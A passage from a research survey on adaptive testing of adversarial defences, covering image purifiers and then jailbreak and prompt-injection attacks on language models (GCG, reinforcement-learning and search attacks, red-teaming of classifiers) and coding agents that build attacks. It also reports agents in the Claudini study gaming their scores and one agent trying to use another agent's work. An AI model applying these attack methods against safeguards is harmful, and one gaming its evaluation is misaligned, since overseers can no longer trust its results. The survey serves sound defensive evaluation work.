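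The original evaluation of ADP used BPDA, although every step of the purifier had a usable gradient. Ten steps of Auto-PGD, with 200 draws per step, halved ADP's accuracy to 33.7%. Lee and Kim later measured 33.5% with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, and this agreement despite the different settings makes the figure more believable.

### SOAP and the low-entropy defence

SOAP cleans an image by making the classifier's outputs agree on two transformed copies of it. It looks for a small change to x that minimises

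‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the transformations. It does this with five gradient steps at each of eleven purification budgets and keeps the best result. In the original evaluation FGSM often did better than PGD, a published warning sign of masked gradients. Croce and colleagues used BPDA, but averaged the classifier's gradient over all the intermediate images in the cleaning process instead of taking it only at the last one. After 1,000 steps, SOAP's accuracy was 3.7%.

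Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, propose an addition to SOAP called REAL. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0.06 when a classifier splits its probability 99 to 1 between two classes, and 0.69 for an even split. Ma and colleagues observe that adversarial examples often get a wrong label with low entropy. REAL first changes the image to raise the entropy, then changes it again to lower it, in the hope that the prediction settles on the right class. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with the 1,000-step attack that broke SOAP:

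| Defence | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 17.2% |
| SOAP | 3.6% | 11.3% |
| SOAP with REAL | 18.7% | 20.5% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that REAL gives significant protection even when the attacker knows the whole process. The top row makes this hard to accept, because the 1,000-step attack left an undefended network with 17.2% accuracy, while elsewhere in the same paper 20 steps of ordinary PGD reduced undefended networks of both types to 0%. The 1,000-step attack is therefore not working properly, and REAL's result on that network is only 3.3 points higher than the undefended one.

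The paper attributes the improvement to REAL making the gradient direction harder for attackers to identify, which describes gradient masking. The results under ordinary attacks also suggest masking, because accuracy was higher under stronger attacks. On ResNet-18, SOAP with REAL kept 58.3% under single-step FGSM, 62.4% under 20-step PGD and 70.5% under AutoAttack. The paper also lists DiffPure at 88.6% or more under every attack it tried, about twice what Lee and Kim had measured, so those attacks evidently did not get through the purifier.

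REAL has a more specific weakness that the paper's tests don't cover. To protect ordinary images, it returns an image without cleaning it if both the entropy and SOAP's loss are below fixed thresholds. An attacker should therefore look for a confident wrong label that stays the same under SOAP's transformations, because the undefended classifier would then receive the image uncleaned. Ma and colleagues designed an attack that lowers SOAP's loss, but it also raises the entropy, which pushes images away from this gap. Reversing the sign of the entropy term would take little work and make the test much more informative.

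### When does an expensive failure count?

Computing time is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Räber and colleagues trained a network to imitate Lee and Kim's diffusion defence and used it for BPDA on 100 ImageNet images, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Accuracy was 69% under attack and 68% without it. They then attacked a weaker version of the defence, with nine denoising steps, using exact gradients. Its accuracy was about 20% after 100 PGD steps at 8/255, which took two GPUs two days, or 96 GPU-hours.

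A control had already suggested that the imitation was useless. With a budget of 64/255, the imitation left 12% accuracy, not far below the 27% left by random noise. A failed attack is much better evidence when the tester can show that it would have found adversarial examples if any existed. The same code should break the undefended classifier and reduce accuracy to zero at a very large budget. For a purifier, the tester can also shorten the denoising until an exact gradient fits in memory, then check that the approximate gradient works about as well as the exact one.

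Testers should also increase the attack's steps and draws until accuracy stops falling. AID-purifier's one apparent success was on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where its accuracy under attack was 29.1%, compared with 10.5% for its unusually weak base model. A longer attack with 1,000 steps and ten restarts lowered the 29.1% to 25.0%, and a still stronger attack might lower it further.

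*ADBM* argues that a reliable test of DiffPure is worth the heavy computation because an unreliable one gives a false sense of security. Croce and colleagues raise the possibility that slow defences could become an advantage if they require even more computation from the attacker than from the defender. Randomness does increase the attacker's share. Lee and Kim's attack computes 4,000 gradients for an image that the defender cleans once. But the attacker does this only for images worth attacking, while the defender has to clean every image that arrives.

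The long running time of these attacks is a bigger problem for testers than for an attacker who needs to get only one image past a filter. Räber and colleagues needed about an hour and a half of GPU time per image, so the full CIFAR-10 test set would take 15,000 GPU-hours at the same rate. They used 64 images. Kassis and colleagues used 256, which leaves a sampling error of nearly five percentage points either way on the 17.19% for DiffPure.

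## Does adaptive testing carry over to language models?

Language models face two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safety training, so the model gives help it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data the model reads, such as an email or a web page, that makes the model act against its user. Papers on both usually report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attack works. Testing with a weak attack makes this rate too low, just as it makes robust accuracy too high.

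The reasons for adaptive testing apply equally to text, but the methods need more work. PGD relies on small steps, a smooth loss and a perturbation budget, and text has no natural version of any of them.

### Ranking words with a gradient

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can make a pixel one level brighter but can't make a similarly small change to a token, because a slightly changed embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token. The attacker also can't try every string, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹²⁵ possible strings of 25 tokens to add.

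Attackers can still use gradients to choose which tokens to try. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to estimate how swapping one token for another would change the loss. It runs the model on a sample of the most promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats.

The runs are necessary because a gradient is only reliable for small changes to an embedding, and replacing a token makes a large one. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, the attacker wants to lower a loss of e² − e, and the current token is at 0, where the slope is −1. For tokens at 0.5 and 2, the slope predicts changes in loss of −0.5 and −2. The real changes are −0.25 and +2, so the token at 2, which ranks first by gradient, makes the attack worse.

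According to Nasr and colleagues, a typical run takes 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials in total, to optimise 20 tokens.

In GCG, testing candidates may matter more than using the gradient to rank them. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) compared GCG with a version that picked its candidates at random and was otherwise identical. Over 50 prompts, with results averaged across repeated runs, the random version did about as well. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) found that random candidates did worse on a different model, so the gradient can help. But random candidates selected with a better loss beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin.

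### Choosing a loss for text

In a jailbreak, GCG usually tries to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. If the tokens y₁ to yₘ spell out that opening and x is the prompt, the loss is

−[ log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) ]

A model can agree and then write something harmless. Geisler and colleagues show a case in which GCG raised the probability of the agreeable opening above 60%, but the rest of the answer was of no use to an attacker. A better value of this loss therefore does not necessarily mean a better attack, which makes the loss inconsistent in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues used for image defences.

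Geisler and colleagues instead maximise the average harmfulness H(y) of the model's answers y, as scored by a second language model. EOT's simple average of gradients does not work here, because the distribution of answers depends on the prompt. The attack uses a different identity:

∇ₓ E[ H(y) ] = E[ H(y) · ∇ₓ log P(y | x) ]

In practice the attack samples a few answers, then makes those with above-average harm scores more likely and the others less likely. The usual loss is the special case where the only sample is the fixed opening.

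They tested the new loss on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 35% to 73%. The rate rose from 2% to 23% on a version protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model's internal signals to break down when it produces harmful text. The rate on the protected version reached 50% when the attack started from harmful answers already obtained from the unprotected model, but that test covered only requests for which an attack on the unprotected model had worked.

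Pandya and colleagues designed a loss to attack a prompt-injection defence called SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input marked as data. GCG had almost never succeeded against it. Their loss uses attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. It falls as more attention goes to the injected instruction. They minimised this loss first and then ran ordinary GCG from the result. With 25 added tokens, the combined attack succeeded in 57.5% of 40 cases on a protected Llama 3 model, compared with 32.5% for GCG alone. On a protected Mistral model, the rates were 77.5% and 57.5%.

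### No budget and no answer key

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than image robustness, which is also unsolved. They warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

Part of their case concerns the perturbation budget, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. Image attacks need one because if the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the label "dog" is correct. With language models, a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so most researchers let the attacker write anything. Without a budget, testers cannot plot the attack's success against the budget's size, ε, and they have no maximum change for a robustness certificate to cover.

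When an unlimited attack fails on images, the test is faulty. With language models, such a failure is also harder to interpret, because a model that refused every request would resist even an unlimited jailbreak. The nearest substitute for this check is to confirm that the attack works on the same model without the defence.

The other difficulty is deciding whether an attack has worked. An image label is right or wrong, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and that an attacker can fool them. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence gets a nearly perfect score.

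Tests can overstate or understate a defence's security. A successful attack on images leaves behind an input that anyone can check, but a reported success on text may be false. Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attacker raised its score against one defence by repeating a string many times. The higher score was not evidence about the defence's security, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

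Rando and colleagues also address the objection that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. They reply that researchers who cannot solve a small, formal problem have little hope of solving a vague one. Another objection is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the model must never output or to test that it never does.

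Rando and colleagues' argument is strongest for jailbreaks and weaker for prompt injection, where the attacker often wants a specific action, such as sending an email, and software can check whether it happened. They accept this, but note that realistic test environments are expensive to build.

### Twelve defences under attack

The largest adaptive test of text defences is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and Nasr and colleagues later published at the USENIX Security conference. They attacked twelve defences of four types:

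- Prompting defences add instructions. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds text optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defences teach the model to resist known attacks. The three in the study were circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Filters use a separate model to flag attacks: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
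- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden test. Data Sentinel checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key, and MELON checks whether the model takes the same actions when a different request replaces the user's.

The study defined three levels of access: the weights and gradients, the output scores, or only the generated text. It used four kinds of attack. The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed prompts, saw the results and was trained to produce more of what worked. The search attack kept a pool of candidate prompts, which one language model rewrote and another scored. The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

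The table shows results on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model uses tools such as email and calendars. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard template, and the search attack could make up to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
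| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not be used to measure what any defence added. On Gemini, PIGuard helped most, but with it the system completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

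Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. The GPT-5 Mini results don't quite support this, because spotlighting lowered the search attack's success from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would explain with 80 cases. They believe a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. This is plausible, because they ran the search only once per case, but they did not test it.

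The gap between the earlier claims and the new results was just as wide for the remaining defences. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. Hand-written attacks had almost never worked on StruQ, but the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attack got past it every time and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases and GCG in 96%.

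Against circuit breakers, a reinforcement learning attack succeeded on every HarmBench request tested. Geisler and colleagues had measured success rates of 2% with GCG and 23% with their improved loss. The two studies used different set-ups, but a tester who had stopped after either of the weaker attacks would have badly overestimated the defence.

Knowing the design also helped. The search attack's success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B was 76% without information about how the defence worked and 95% with full details. In the reinforcement-learning tests, the attacking model received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. The human entrants did not know which defences they might face, so their successes show that persistent, inventive people can beat a defence without a description of it.

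The search attack succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that human entrants also tried, while at least one entrant succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the entrants, because it counts a success by any of up to several hundred people against a single run of the search attack. If ten attackers each had an independent 30% chance in a scenario, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

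### The same mistakes, and one difference

Testing a language model defence with a fixed set of prompts resembles testing an image defence with attacks built for an earlier one. According to *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), the near-zero attack success rates first reported for StruQ and SecAlign came mainly from tests with a single injected instruction. Nasr and colleagues compare training a language model on known attacks to training an image classifier on weak, precomputed perturbations, which also failed to protect against stronger attacks. The language model filters failed as image detectors had, because an attacker can fool the model and the filter together.

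Text differs from images most in how hard it is to follow the gradient. On images, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign that the defence masks the gradient, but on text this is common even without masking. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and recommend the other three kinds. Their study provides little evidence of how much worse gradient attacks are, because they ran GCG on only one defence, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. The results on circuit breakers and SecAlign are better evidence that a low success rate under GCG is little reason to think a defence is robust.

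A gradient attack can still work when it is tailored to the defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examines a detector that looks for two signals inside the model, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking. The detector's reported attack success rate was 0% in some settings, but a version of GCG broke it by pushing the harmful-content signal below its threshold. The paper proposes a replacement that compares signals across several layers. The best attack on the replacement with full white-box knowledge succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is an unusually demanding test for a text defence, though an attack by someone other than the defence's designers would be more convincing.

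### How strong are the adaptive tests of 2026?

Some defenders now call a test adaptive when the attacker simply gets several tries. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) combine spotlighting, a reminder of the model's safety duties and a final check in which the model reviews its own answer. They tested this defence on 300 HarmBench requests, first with one fixed prompt each and then against a small language model that could make ten attempts.

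| Defence | Qwen 2.5 7B: fixed | Qwen 2.5 7B: ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B: fixed | Llama 3.1 8B: ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the reminder and spotlighting were indistinguishable when tested with the fixed prompts, but the repeated attack succeeded almost twice as often against spotlighting as against the reminder. The layered defence did best on both models, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written to look suspicious was 10 to 18 percentage points higher.

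The attacker in this test adapted very little. It did not know which defence it faced, and hiding the model's replies from it made little difference. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, it beat the layered defence on 41 without seeing the replies and on 48 when it could see them. Most of the increase came from repeated attempts. The test improves on fixed prompts but falls well short of the adaptive attacks that Athalye and colleagues defined, and Bayoumi and colleagues describe their success rates as lower bounds.

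Anthropic ran a much larger test with human testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens every conversation using the model's internal signals and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant an attack that worked on all eight questions.

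This is strong evidence that breaking the system takes a lot of effort, but weaker evidence that the new version is safer than earlier ones. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the oldest version. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the rate for the version just before the new one, five in 569,000, the probability is about 48%. Its testers did not find a universal jailbreak either, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

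Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be more secure on average, but they see little progress in the worst case, which matters more as models become more capable. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) reported a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, the family that includes Anthropic's system.

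Another approach is to limit what a successful injection can do. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan the model's actions before it reads untrusted data, because the team's attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, and note that such defences suit only some tasks. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a related design in which ordinary code outside the model uses only trusted inputs to choose the operation and authorise any action. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text cannot change either decision, provided the code is sound and labels each source correctly. An injected instruction can still affect what the model writes. The system prevented this in 94% of cases on a held-out test and 87% under adaptive attack. Unlike these measured rates, the proof about actions also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

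## Can adaptive attacks be built automatically?

After breaking thirteen defences by hand, Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. For example, they defeated the detector from *The Odds are Odd* by matching a clean image's logits, but to break k-Winners-Take-All they had to average the slope over thousands of random perturbations.

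This is a good argument against relying on one fixed attack, but a weaker one against a program that picks a different attack for each defence. Tramèr and colleagues also found that they needed only well-known tools, which suggests that a program could at least try combinations of them.

### Searching through known techniques

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a program. They took published adaptive attacks apart and sorted the pieces into three groups:

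- Search methods, such as PGD, Auto-PGD, Square Attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, along with their settings. The settings include the number of steps and whether to average over the defence's randomness.
- Losses, including cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and logit matching. Each can aim away from the true class, towards chosen wrong classes, or both, and can use either logits or probabilities.
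- Changes to the network during the attack. The program can delete any layer whose input and output have the same size, or apply BPDA with one of three substitutes.

The program uses the changed network only to make the altered images, and checks them on the real defence.

For each new defence, the program first tries every possible network change with a standard attack and keeps the best one. It then runs 64 candidate attacks on 100 images each, using earlier results to decide which settings to try next. It tests the best 16 on 200 images, and the best four of those on 400. One round therefore takes 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 if all 64 candidates ran on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Two more rounds look for attacks that work on the images where earlier attacks failed.

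Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defences, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack to handle defences with no usable gradient. The program lowered robust accuracy 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points further than AutoAttack did on ten of the defences. It did about as well on the rest, typically in half the time. It gained at most 0.08 points on the five adversarially trained networks from the top of RobustBench, so it helped mainly against defences that had unusual components.

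A harder test is to compare the search with hand-made attacks that use techniques missing from the program:

| Defence (CIFAR-10) | AutoAttack | Automated search | Hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

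The program beat the hand-made attack on the first defence only when it could use eight attacks in a row. With the usual three, accuracy was 39.54%. For the second defence, Yao and colleagues removed the method that Tramèr and colleagues had used, to see whether the program could find another attack that worked. For the third, the program lacked the search along a line that had brought accuracy to 0%, and it selected a rather weak form of PGD. This got past the detector because it did not make the classifier overconfident. An expert might never have tried such a weak attack, and Yao and colleagues had kept outdated methods in the library for cases like this.

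Trying every option also helps with BPDA. On thermometer encoding, using the identity as the substitute left the defence with 18.5% accuracy, while a small trained network left it with 3.7%. On a JPEG defence, the identity worked better, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9% for the trained network.

The program can still fail to expose a weak defence. At a budget of 4/255, it reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training only to 63.56%, hardly better than AutoAttack's 64.91%. The default settings allowed each attack at most three seconds per image, and Yao and colleagues had to decide for themselves that this was too short. When they raised the limit to 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70%, and the final attack took 38 hours to run instead of 100 minutes.

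The program can also use only techniques that people have already put into it. It could not have merged a classifier and its detector into one network, as Carlini and Wagner did, because its library has no such operation. Yao and colleagues accepted this limit and expected experts to keep inventing attacks while software took over the trial and error. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang automated the narrower task of choosing which existing attacks to combine.

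### Can a language model do the whole job?

A language model can read a defence's paper and write new code, so it is not confined to a fixed library. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well models do this.

They began with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years. A simple classifier reduced these to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might describe defences. The team then hand-picked 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team also added 24 exercises from a self-study course, which are real defences rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

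For each defence, an agent has access to the paper, the source code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return an altered version of each image within the budget, and may use any method and any amount of computation. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report each defence's accuracy under attack, but they also count a defence as broken if that accuracy falls below half its accuracy without an attack.

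Their agent works in four stages. It gets the defence running as a function from image to class probabilities, makes that function differentiable, tries a single FGSM step to check that the gradient is useful, and then extends the attack to many steps. The last two rows of the table come from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at a conference that July.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
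|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Messy code accounts for much of the gap between exercises and real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, completed a useful FGSM step on 13 and broke 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, getting the defence to run in that form. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked.

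The other failures have more to do with adaptive attacks. Once, the model replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the pixel values, which gives no information about how to fool the classifier. When the gradients pointed the wrong way, the agent never worked out how to repair them. Results varied widely between defences. Agents cut k-Winners-Take-All from 85% to 2% and the first version of Sabre from 99.8% to 3.1%. The best agent cut "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" only from 85.2% to 83.7%, while experts had reduced it to 10.9%.

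Some of these defences had published breaks that the models could have seen in training. Any such exposure probably did not help much, because giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate.

A perfect attacker would probably score below 100% on the real defences, because some of them work. For example, the network from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* is 88.7% accurate without an attack in this benchmark. The outside evaluator who ran 1,000 random starts against it reduced its accuracy to 52.9%, which is still well above the halfway mark. A score of 37% therefore represents more than 37% of the breakable defences.

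The score is also old, because Opus 4 came out in May 2025. Coding agents have since become much better at running unfamiliar software, the step where half of the earlier failures occurred. The 2025 figures help show which steps are hard, but they are a poor estimate of what an agent could do now.

### Agents that rewrite the attack algorithm

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, had coding agents try to improve optimisation algorithms such as GCG, which are used in white-box attacks on language models, rather than study defences or write prompts. These algorithms look for a short string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen text.

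The agent, at first Claude Opus 4.6, starts with more than 30 published methods and their results. It then repeats a loop on its own:

1. Read the existing code and scores.
2. Propose a new algorithm and write it in Python.
3. Run it on a set of training targets.
4. Use the results to plan the next version.

The researchers score every finished algorithm on targets the agent has not seen. All methods get the same number of added tokens and the same compute budget, counted in arithmetic operations. This prevents an algorithm from winning just by running longer. In the main experiment, the budget was 10¹⁷ operations. For a model with seven billion parameters and 25 tokens in total, that allows about 286,000 runs of the model, or 95,000 if every run also computes a gradient.

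In this experiment each target text was ten random tokens, so an algorithm could not exploit its meaning. The agent worked on three models in turn over 100 experiments. For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues tuned the settings of 25 existing methods with Optuna, a standard optimisation tool, for 100 trials each. The table shows the loss on unseen targets, where lower is better, for one of the two agent-made algorithms with the best average.

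| Model | Used by the agent? | Best earlier method | Agent's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | Yes | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 2.01 | 0.77 |

The agent's algorithm averages 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best single earlier method after tuning. But earlier methods still do better on two of the five models. A tester who ran every earlier method and kept the best one for each model would average 2.00, close to the agent's result, but would need many times as much computation.

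The algorithms also worked on Meta-SecAlign, a family of models that the agents had not used and that were trained to resist prompt injection. The researchers tested this transfer by running the same algorithms afresh on the new model, with access to its gradients. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best algorithms from Opus 4.6 and from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded in all 50 test cases. One from GPT-5.5 reached 92%, and the strongest tuned baseline reached 82%. The paper's original version, from March 2026, put the best baseline at 56%, so the agents' reported lead has shrunk from 44 percentage points to 18.

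In another experiment, the agent attacked a single open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful requests. The agent developed its algorithms on one request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. In the March version, the best algorithm got up to 40% of those requests past the model, compared with at most 10% for the existing methods tested.

The agents got these results mostly by merging parts of published methods and then tuning the settings. They came closest to new ideas in finding ways to escape when a search got stuck. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They regard the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, partly because their set-up let the agent run only complete attacks, whereas a human researcher would stop to examine a half-finished one.

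The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the attack. In the filter experiment, after about 95 versions, Claude began searching for lucky random seeds and starting each run from the previous run's answer. The training loss fell from 1.188 to 0.028, but the attack did no better on unseen requests. GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that it could copy the target text into the starting input. In a run meant to give agents only GCG to build on, the GPT-5.5 agent found a Claude agent working on the same machines and tried to use the Claude agent's solutions. The researchers stopped that run and went back to an earlier point.

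### Does recombining known methods count as adapting?

By Athalye and colleagues' definition, an adaptive attack requires knowledge of the finished defence but not a new idea. Yao and colleagues' program meets this definition because it chooses each attack by testing candidates on the defence it is attacking.

Combining known changes to an attack can also reveal weaknesses that people miss. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example involving attacks that try to reconstruct a model's training data. Struppek and colleagues had tested a defence called NegLS against several changes to the attack, including a different loss and a different learning rate. They did not combine cross-entropy loss with a higher learning rate, so they missed a weakness that the later paper reports. A program that tries combinations systematically is well suited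 to catching such oversights.

*Claudini* is a less clear case. The agents developed the algorithms used on Meta-SecAlign without seeing that defence, so the attack was strong but hardly adaptive. In the filter experiment the agent did work on the defended model, but the researchers had already chosen a target text that would make the filter skip its reasoning and approve the request. The agent only got better at producing that text. Tramèr and colleagues called choosing the right objective the key component of an adaptive attack, and in *Claudini* people still made that choice.

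### Automated research as a minimum test

Panfilov and colleagues propose that every new defence should have to survive attacks developed by a research agent, and say that a defence that fails this test cannot credibly be called robust. The second claim is hard to dispute, because a successful attack counts whether a person or an agent designed it. For image defences, the cost of such testing also appears to be low. Carlini and colleagues spent between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence on model use, and the search by Yao and colleagues ran on a single graphics card.

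It is less clear what passing an automated attack would show, because automated attackers vary widely in strength. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tests a prompt-injection detector with AutoDojo, in which a language model rewrites each injection using feedback from earlier attempts. The model gets six rounds, whereas the search attack by Nasr and colleagues could make 800 queries per case. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, tried AutoDojo with one model and found that it added little to the original attacks. The paper leaves this result out of its adaptive tests on the grounds that AutoDojo put too little pressure on the defence. Leaving it out is better than calling the defence robust, but it also means that a defender can run an automated attacker and learn almost nothing about how robust the defence is.

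A useful minimum test would therefore have to specify the agent, its compute budget and the information it gets about the defence. It would also need a control, such as a check that the same agent can break the undefended model or a similar defence with a known weakness.

The token-forcing loss in *Claudini* is easy to compute, but many attacks on language models have no such score. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a similar loop in which a coding agent rewrites a program for generating jailbreaks and keeps the changes that score better. A panel of three judges provides the scores. Rando and colleagues had warned that attackers can fool such judges, and an agent that runs hundreds of experiments against a judge has many chances to fool it by accident. *Claudini*'s agents exploited their score even though it didn't involve a judge.

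Human experts would still have to set the attacker's goal, check that the attack stays within the threat model and decide whether a failed search is evidence of robustness. They have also supplied most of the techniques that the automated systems recombine. For example, Yao and colleagues included logit matching in their library because people had already used it to break defences by hand. Agents might still learn to do this work, and the evidence on how well they read a defence and choose an objective comes mainly from models of early 2025. For now, an expert can start where the agent stopped and spend time on the objective instead of on tuning step sizes.
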